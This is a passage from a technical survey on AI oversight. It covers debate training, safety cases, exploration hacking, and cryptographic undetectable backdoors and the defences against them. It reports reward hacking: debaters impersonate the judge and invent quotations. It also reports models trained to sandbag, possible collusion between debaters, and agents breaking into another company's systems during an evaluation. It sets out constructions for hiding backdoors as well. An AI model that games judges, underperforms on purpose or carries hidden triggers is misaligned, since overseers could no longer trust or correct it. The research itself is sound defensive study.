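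*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) returned to stories hidden from the judge, but trained the debaters. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said the team first trained a better-calibrated judge, because the AI judge in an earlier study had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time.

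### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google language model to play both sides of a debate about competition mathematics:

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob writes a short criticism, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, which never changes during training, gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right.
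4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The table compares her best accuracy under three kinds of reward.

| Reward based on | Alice's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on her solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
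| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when she trained with Bob. Without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. She began to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. Stable accuracy is useful because nobody would know when to stop training on a task without an answer key.

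Bob's behaviour fits the theorems less well. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Late in training he rarely conceded, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate with long criticisms, and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. After training, they use only Alice's first answer, and they want it to survive the strongest possible attack. But in the theorems, an honest Alice with a correct answer beats every opponent, while a Bob who wins almost every debate is beating correct answers too. The word limit restrains Bob, but it may also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake.

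In another test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A debater may therefore be able to recognise the correct verdict but not convince the judge of it.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. Letting her reply did not help with the stronger judge.

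Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, their debaters could already solve most of the problems, so they limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Alice's accuracy rose in this experiment too, but Bob increasingly won with spurious criticisms.

A weak model is also an imperfect substitute for a human judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such a judge may follow arguments too poorly to give a useful training signal, and that the gap in ability between it and the debaters may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system. At its peak, Alice's accuracy was only eight percentage points above the judge's.

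### When a critic helps without training

Elasky and colleagues prompted existing models instead of training them. A proposer wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. They compared this with a proposer that defended its answer without a critic. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

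| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

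The two small changes could be due to chance. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the critic helped in the first row, where the gap is less than 9 points, but not in the second, where it is 13. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models.

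Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A debate with just a solution and one criticism hardly uses the repeated narrowing that the PSPACE theorem depends on.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting from many samples. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at about $500 per question. The programming solutions that the judge rated highest were less accurate than average. When the judge also read a criticism, the same kind of selection raised accuracy. Adding a reply helped further with programs and visual puzzles, but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

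Choosing Bob's most effective criticisms rather than random ones did not measurably change Alice's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that debate with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone. This may be because their Alice had a whole training run to find the critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

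### Critics of critics

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model both to write mathematical proofs and to find mistakes in them. A verifier rewarded only for its overall verdict can earn full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a mistake. They therefore added "meta-verification", which checks whether the reported mistakes are real. They also rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing problems in its own work. As the proofs became harder to check, the team used more computing power to verify them and turned the results into new training labels without human annotators.

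Li and colleagues describe the method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* as a debate-like protocol. It penalises invented objections, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' experiment Bob scored as much for an invented objection as for a real one if the judge believed it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results in competition mathematics, but the project did not test whether a weak judge can oversee a stronger system.

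These experiments also have not settled whether trained debaters will discover obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues describe much cruder tactics, but their debates have only two or three turns and Bob gets at most 150 words, which leaves little room for an argument with a thousand steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to withstand such arguments, but they leave open how best to build its main features into the training of language models.

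### What a safety case needs besides a theorem

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre. Debate training continues while the agent is in use, so that its behaviour doesn't drift. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques, because it depends on several conditions that a theorem about the debate game cannot guarantee.

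Training has to reach an approximate equilibrium of the game. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of this by having each version of Alice debate versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the run and Alice after about 40%, and they did not appear to be cycling through the same strategies. But a debater can stop improving without having found the best strategy. Bob classified solutions successfully when he had the answer key, which suggests that he had abilities he wasn't using in the debates.

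The debaters must also not withhold their best moves. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries, so a model could avoid being trained to use a good counterargument by never trying it. Its progress would then level off as if it had reached an equilibrium. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on selected tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to bring out the models' abilities in biosecurity and AI research, though the models still did well on related tasks. This shows that models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that they would resist without such training, but Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they know enough about their training.

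Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test in which they told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. A learned goal may be much harder to override than a prompt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge, so they want to start debate training before models are misaligned enough to do this. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was not holding back, but the researchers know of no way to guarantee it reliably.

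Finally, each remaining error must be tolerable on its own. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the next training update. They assume that every error does as much harm as possible and ask how many it would take to sabotage a project.

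Suppose ten errors in one project are too many, and the agent makes 200 decisions per project with an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one project is about 1 in 25,000. But an agent that chooses when to err could make ten errors in one project and none in the next four, and its error rate would still be 1%. Buhl and colleagues would therefore use a paper only if it passes several separate debates.

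The proposed evidence for this condition is mainly an expert analysis of possible attacks. The data centre also has to contain the agent. Lechner and colleagues cite the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, as an example of how hard it is in practice to keep AI systems acting in people's interests. This part of the safety case fails where a single error could be catastrophic.

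### Errors that people share

The safety case also needs human judges who are right often enough. Random mistakes do limited damage because they tend to cancel out. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But if a common bias gives each judge a 60% chance of being wrong on some question, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more judges makes a wrong majority even more likely.

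The same problem arises in training, because a debater is rewarded every time it exploits a shared bias. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts for each solution, which reduced the noise. But Bob still won with long-winded criticisms in the runs without a word limit, because all eight verdicts came from the same model, which was biased toward longer arguments.

Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They assume that a model will imitate human judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Systematic errors could then come from people misjudging the facts or from the model misjudging what people would say. A capable model might also misrepresent human judgment on purpose.

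For the first kind of error, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on questions with known answers, such as math problems. People who judge these debates well may still judge badly when nobody can check the answer. Researchers can look for known biases in such cases but may miss unknown ones, and it is unclear how small the remaining error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues limit their example to AI research partly because they expect fewer moral and emotional biases there, though mistakes in reasoning would remain.

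A judge who sees only one sub-claim can also miss a word whose meaning changes between sub-claims. Cross-examination exposed this trick in the physics trials, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues hope future protocols will combine the two, and they suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge.

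## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The methods so far check a system's answers one at a time. An overseer might prefer to examine the model itself before using it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether such an examination can find a behaviour the model's trainer has hidden.

In the paper's example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications held out from training and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different last digits in the loan amount, gets it approved, and Snoogle sells these changes to applicants. The bank's test doesn't reveal the backdoor because applications with such changes practically never occur by chance.

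Suppose the trigger is a 40-bit password hidden in the last digits of an application. About one in a trillion random applications contains it. This simple backdoor still has two weaknesses. Anyone who inspects the model can find the password, and anyone who sees a doctored application can copy the password from it.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest one takes data and returns a model, while the dishonest one takes the same data and returns a model and a backdoor key. Anyone with the key can take any input and quickly find a very similar one that gets the opposite answer from the model. Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure a model came from.

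A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it using only queries to the model. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even when given the model's full description, including all its weights.

Either kind of undetectability implies that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. Both kinds are also relative to a particular honest training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models produced by one procedure may be easy to detect among those produced by another.

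### Signatures that testers cannot forge

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every model. The backdoored version of a model checks whether one part of its input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer specified in the input. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original model would.

Suppose a tester finds an input on which the two models differ. That input must contain a valid signature, so the tester has forged one without the secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, no polynomial-time tester can do this except with negligible probability, so such a tester will almost always get the same answers from both models. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

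Seeing the weights doesn't help anyone produce a trigger, because the model contains only the public key for checking signatures. Collecting doctored applications doesn't help either, because old signatures don't make new ones easier to forge. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable. But someone who sees the weights may notice that the model is checking signatures, so the theorem guarantees only black-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a four-layer network that checks signatures and might pass for an ordinary trained one, but they could not prove that it would.

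### Random weights that hide a pattern

Their white-box theorems concern a simpler kind of model, one trained by random-feature learning. The trainer draws the weights of the first layer at random, then adjusts only how the model combines that layer's outputs, called features, into an answer.

Snoogle follows this procedure on the bank's data but tampers with the random numbers so that, along one secret direction, the first-layer weights cluster around regularly spaced values. Each feature in this model is a cosine, which repeats at regular intervals, so moving an input by the right amount in the secret direction reverses the sign of every feature and therefore reverses the model's answer.

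The proof is a reduction. Suppose the bank had an efficient test for this backdoor. Then someone could check whether a list of numbers was honestly random or secretly bunched by using the numbers as a model's first layer, training the rest of the model and running the bank's test. Distinguishing the two kinds of list is a form of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, and solving it efficiently would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that researchers believe to be hard even for quantum computers.

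A second version uses features that are zero whenever their input is negative. Its weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's numbers. Detecting this is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. The key can only turn rejections into approvals.

The bank might demand a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Snoogle could supply a valid proof, because it did run that program on that data. The bank would also have to make sure that the random numbers were chosen honestly. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The key is the difference between an original input and its doctored version, so anyone who sees one such pair can work it out.

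### Hiding the signature check by obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for natural training procedures could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They thought the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation was too weak to hide the signature check. The guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function, and a backdoored model answers differently from a clean one when it receives a valid signature.

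In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) showed that indistinguishability obfuscation is strong enough if the honest models are obfuscated too. They assume that a company trains a model by any method, obfuscates it to protect trade secrets and private training data, and releases it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every such procedure has a backdoor with both properties.

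Cryptographers have a standard way to get around the difference between the two functions. It uses a program that stretches 128 random bits into 256 random-looking ones. The model checks whether stretching part of its input gives a certain fixed string. If someone picks that string at random, almost certainly no input produces it. The check then never succeeds, so the model computes the same function as before, and obfuscation hides the check. Someone can then replace the string with one that the program did produce. No efficient test can detect the switch, but whoever made it knows an input that passes the check.

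This result is limited because even the honest models must contain obfuscated Boolean circuits, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out. The theorem shows that a bank can't tell one scrambled network from another, but not that anyone can hide a backdoor in an ordinary network. A bank that expected an ordinary network would have reason to suspect a scrambled one. Known obfuscation methods are also far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

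They also extend the idea to language models. A sentence has no last digits in which to hide a signature, so they hide it using steganography, which conceals a message in innocent-looking text. They assume that a suitable steganographic method is available.

### What this means for certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. A classifier without any is called robust. Suppose a training procedure always produces robust classifiers, and an efficient certifier approves 99% of them after inspecting their weights. Now suppose the procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example. The certifier must also approve about 99% of the backdoored classifiers, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

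If a certifier can only query a classifier, the signature backdoor makes this argument apply to every training procedure, including future ones. If the certifier also has access to the weights, the argument applies only to procedures that have a white-box undetectable backdoor. A certifier can also avoid the problem by approving very few of the procedure's classifiers, or by asking for evidence about how the trainer produced them.

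The lattice-based backdoor of 2022 is a poor example of this danger because its key gives Snoogle no real advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the key can use much smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring adversarial examples require, but they did not analyse what an attacker without the key could achieve. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

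The same attack must work about equally well on honestly trained models of this kind, or someone could use it to tell them apart from backdoored ones. So the honestly trained models were already not robust. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the model's ordinary weaknesses are a greater risk to the bank. This criticism doesn't apply to the signature backdoor, which nobody can use without the key.

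### A backdoor that withstands unlimited computing power

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues presented a statistically undetectable backdoor for deep networks. Even a tester with all the weights and unlimited time is only slightly better than chance at telling whether a network has the backdoor. They also prove that the backdoor's key lets its owner do something nobody else can do efficiently.

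Someone with the key can produce colliding inputs, two different inputs with almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to convert pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. They used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's list was much closer to the original's than the list for another ankle boot was. An attacker might use such collisions to cause false matches in a system that compares images.

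The key gives its holder much narrower power than Snoogle had in the loan example. The holder can use it to change an application into a different one with nearly the same score, but not to turn a rejection into an approval.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer compresses an input of n numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. It does so with random weights from a normal distribution, which training never changes.
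2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance is the distortion, β.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each constraint is reasonable. Random compression roughly preserves the distances between data points. To make networks more robust, some researchers already limit how much the networks can stretch distances. And computers store data with finite precision. But the second constraint rules out many ordinary classifiers, because a layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores must give some distant points the same scores. The experiment therefore used a network that outputs longer lists of numbers.

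The proof is easiest to see when the first layer has a single output, such as the sum of 100 input numbers, each multiplied by a random weight. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to put a plus or minus sign in front of each weight, and some of them make the signed weights add up to almost exactly zero. For long lists of weights, no known efficient method finds signs that bring this sum anywhere near its smallest possible size. But a dishonest trainer can choose the signs first and then draw random weights that nearly cancel with those signs. The signs then serve as the key, because adding 1 to the input numbers with a plus sign and subtracting 1 from the others hardly changes the layer's output.

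A tester with unlimited time could find these signs, but honest weights have such signs too. The trainer's method favours lists of weights with more good choices of signs, but almost all lists have nearly the same number, so this hardly changes the distribution of the weights.

The second constraint prevents anyone without the key from finding equally good collisions. The later layers can't bring distant points close together, so any two inputs that end up close together must already be close after the first layer. Finding collisions as good as the key's without having it would require solving lattice problems that researchers believe to be hard.

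### The two bounds

The first bound caps the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models at about √(m/n). This distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart.

The second bound is on the backdoor's strength, which is the distance between the two outputs in the best collision an efficient outsider can find, divided by the largest such distance in a collision made with the key. A strength above 1 means the key is useful. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about 2^(n/m)/(β√(nm)).

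Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, so if a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, no test can classify it correctly more than 55% of the time. The strength is at least 2¹⁰⁰/(1,000β), or about 10²⁷/β.

The distortion β can grow quickly with depth. The leaky ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged but divides negative ones by 100, so each layer may multiply β by 100. The guaranteed strength is still about 10¹⁷ with five layers, but it falls below 1 with 14, where the theorem no longer gives the owner any guaranteed advantage.

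The bound on detection is nearly the best possible. An efficient test can sum the squares of the first-layer weights, which tend to be slightly smaller in a backdoored model, and gain an advantage of order √(m/n). This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so the backdoor doesn't meet the 2022 definition of undetectability. Someone with enough models from the same dishonest supplier could combine the evidence from all of them.

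In small experiments with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the key brought the first layer's output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero. The best of three other methods got no closer than 0.03. But Bogdanov and colleagues planted cancellations far more exact than an honest layer of this size would contain, so the statistical guarantee doesn't cover these backdoors. They consider it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect them.

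The bounds also provide little information about the clothing network, which compresses 784 numbers into 256. Even without distortion, the formula gives a strength of only about 0.02.

The same key could prove who trained a model. The trainer would reveal the key, and anyone could then check that the model gives nearly the same output on two inputs that differ by it.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the planted-structure argument to pre-trained image classifiers, though it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original altered by noise.

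### How language models differ

The cryptographic assumptions don't depend on the kind of model. Most of the other assumptions do not fit the way developers build language models.

| Assumption | Result that needs it | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can only query the model | Signatures, 2022 | For users of a hosted model, but not for its developer or for anyone with the weights |
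| One hidden layer of random weights that training never changes | Random features, 2022 | No, they have many layers and training changes them |
| Honest models are obfuscated | Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024 | No |
| The first layer is random, compressing and never trained | Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | No, the first layer is normally trained |
| Later layers keep distant points apart | Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Not in general |
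| Inputs are whole numbers | Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, but not in a form that suits the key |

Language models start from random weights, which a dishonest trainer could tamper with. But training then changes the weights, and the white-box proofs do not show that a hidden pattern would survive training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason and leave open whether a trainer could make such a backdoor last.

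Keeping distant points apart also conflicts with what a language model has to do. Two differently worded questions with the same answer should lead to nearly the same prediction of the next word. Such collisions are easy to find without a key.

The last row concerns text, which is made up of separate tokens. In the usual mathematical description, the first layer receives each token as a long list of zeros with a single 1. Adding 1 or −1 to every entry gives a list that doesn't represent any token, so no one could type the altered input as text.

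The signature theorem fits language models best, because it allows any architecture and any training method. A user who writes the whole prompt doesn't need to keep the change to the input small, although a long string of random-looking characters might attract attention. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot rule out such a backdoor, however many prompts they try. A developer can also examine the weights and the training records, and no theorem here shows that a backdoor in an ordinary language model would escape that examination.

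## Protecting against a backdoor without finding it

The bank can examine the model and still miss a backdoor because it doesn't know which input would reveal it. But an applicant who uses the backdoor has to submit a doctored application, which gives the bank the trigger as well as the model. The bank could then try to recognise the trigger, or to answer in a way that doesn't depend on the backdoor.

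### A game with a random trigger

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues studied the first option as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class F of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
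4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

In the loan example, Snoogle would find out which customer is about to apply and only then tailor the model to that application.

The defender could do almost no better than guess if the attacker knew the trigger x* before choosing f. For example, if the allowed functions are those that output 1 on exactly one 40-bit string, the attacker could let f output 1 on x* and let f* output 1 on some other random string. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one random string, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0.

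In the actual game the attacker has to choose f first. If every string is equally likely to be the trigger, f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so f* has to output 1 there. A defender who objects whenever the function outputs 1 loses less than once in a trillion games.

The game also covers only triggers drawn at random from D. With the signature backdoor of 2022, Snoogle alters the application after the model is finished, and a signed application is not a random draw from D, so the theorems about the game give no protection against this backdoor.

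### Predicting the answer and taking a vote

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender with unlimited computing time loses with probability of order d × ε, where d is the VC dimension of F. The probability never exceeds 1/2, because the defender can always guess.

The defender uses the suspect function to label random examples, then predicts the answer on the given input from these examples alone. If the function gives a different answer, the defender suspects a backdoor.

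The prediction method comes from David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Given m − 1 labelled examples, it mislabels a new random input with probability at most d/m. Suppose the defender has received f* and x*. If the examples include none of the changed inputs, f and f* label them identically, so the prediction is probably f(x*), which differs from f*(x*).

If m is about 1/(5ε), a batch of m examples includes a changed input at most a fifth of the time. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh batches and takes a majority vote, so a few contaminated batches don't change the result. More votes don't help on inputs where the prediction method itself tends to fail. Allowing for those inputs, the defender loses with probability at most about 3d/m, or 15dε. An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an input where the method tends to fail.

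No defender can do much better. In a simplified version of the argument, the attacker takes d inputs that F shatters, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. The attacker then labels the inputs at random to define f. With probability (d − 1)ε, the trigger is one of the rare inputs. In that case, reversing its label gives another equally likely labeling, so the defender can only guess.

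The defence works well for a small class. For example, a rule that adds up nine weighted numbers from a loan application and approves if the total is high enough has a VC dimension of 10. If the attacker can change one input in a million, a defender using 200,000 examples per vote loses at most about 0.015% of games.

Suppose, for illustration, that a network with ten billion parameters has a VC dimension d of ten billion. To lose at most 1% of games, the defender needs ε, the fraction of inputs the attacker can change, to be below about one in 15 trillion, and each vote takes three trillion examples. If the attacker can change one input in ten billion, dε is 1, and the worst-case attack forces the defender to guess in almost every game.

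Christiano and colleagues explain the result by saying that an attacker who may change a function's output on very few inputs must choose a strange function. A more ordinary function that nearly agrees with it will probably lack the change. They also describe a defence that picks such a function at random, favouring those that rarely disagree with the suspect one, and compares their outputs on the given input. This defence gives the same bound up to a logarithmic factor.

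### Defenders with limited computing power

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method takes exponential time, but if a class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can make its predictions with the efficient learner instead. Every such class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as ε is smaller than the inverse of some polynomial.

Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

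Suppose x* leads to a leaf at depth j in the original tree and depth k in the backdoored one. Any input that matches x* on every bit checked on either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, then j + k is at least 60, and at least one of the leaves has depth 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or less than one in a million. So if the defender sees a leaf that deep, the tree is probably the backdoored one.

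This defence looks at how the tree computes its answer instead of learning from examples. Doing the same for logical formulas is harder. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that would pass a check for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. The formula's output differs from the original's on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

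If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The attacker's original program uses a secret key to assign each input a random-looking bit. Once the attacker knows the trigger, x*, it makes a "punctured" key, which gives the same bits on every other input but doesn't help anyone predict the bit at x*. The backdoored program uses the punctured key and has the wrong bit for x* hard-coded. The attacker obfuscates both programs.

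We can see why the defender can't tell the original program from the backdoored one by comparing each with a third program, which uses the punctured key but has the correct bit written in. The third program computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored program only in the written-in bit. A defender who noticed that difference could tell the correct bit from a random one using only the punctured key, which no efficient program can do. With 128-bit inputs, the backdoor changes the output on one input in 2¹²⁸. A defender with unlimited time would almost always catch it, but an efficient one does hardly better than guessing at random.

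The attacker needs full control of the program for this. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only mislabel training data cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

Filters outside a language model also face computational limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, possibly contrived ones, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

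### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The approach works when the right answer for one input follows from the right answers for others.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80 = 17, then 45 − 80 = 65, and then 17 + 65 = 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with new random numbers, the most common result is therefore almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

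A similar method works when the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 numbers, and someone may have doctored the entry x* for one house. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, choosing them so that each one, taken by itself, is distributed like an ordinary input. The defender then runs the model on both points and extrapolates linearly from the two prices to estimate the price at x*. If the model is accurate, a backdoor can affect only a few ordinary inputs, so both prices are probably about right. Taking the median of several such estimates limits the effect of an occasional bad one.

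Unlike in the game above, the attacker may choose x*. The defender needs no labelled data and never looks at the weights. The number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs.

But the method magnifies small errors. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. If x* is at the centre, the two points are usually close to each other and far from x*, so a small error in either price tilts the line a lot. Under the theorem, the final error can be up to 20n times the model's error, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the model would have to be within $5 on most houses to guarantee an estimate within $10,000.

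If some labelled data is available and the noise in the true answers is purely random, a refined method reduces this factor somewhat and removes any systematic bias. The basic method also extends to polynomials, but the errors grow much faster. For degree k, the factor is of order (nk²)ᵏ, which is 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 numbers, ignoring constants.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to clean a whole model when its inputs are bits. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a given group of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. If the true function gives substantial weight to every parity it uses, any sufficiently accurate model must give noticeable weight to the same parities, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender finds these parities by querying the model, estimates their weights from fresh labelled data,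 and builds a new model from them. The attacker's choices have practically no influence on the new model.

For example, this method works in polynomial time for decision trees of depth log n, where n is the number of input bits. A standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 input bits.

All these guarantees assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the true answers are close to a particular kind of function, such as a linear one. The bank can check a model's accuracy on a sample, but it generally has to trust that the second assumption holds. There is little reason to expect loan decisions to follow a linear function, and even less reason to expect this of the text a language model writes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one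 day work on real models.

### Adding noise to the input

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that doesn't require the true answers to have such a simple form. The bank makes several copies of an application, adds random noise to each, and combines the model's answers. If the trigger is in the last digits of the loan amount, changing the amount by a few dollars usually destroys it.

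The bank has to know how much a trigger can change an application, because the noise must be slightly larger than that change. If Snoogle knows what noise to expect, it can hide the trigger in a feature the noise doesn't change, such as whether the address contains "Street" or "St." A trigger might also withstand so much noise that the amount needed to remove it would make the model useless on honest applications.

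Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out another weakness. A dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen target, so that all the noisy copies get the wrong answer. Their method avoids this by querying the model on ordinary random inputs instead of ones near the target.

The bank could also train the model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. But the 2022 paper shows how to build signature backdoors that survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

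### Raising an alarm or giving a better answer

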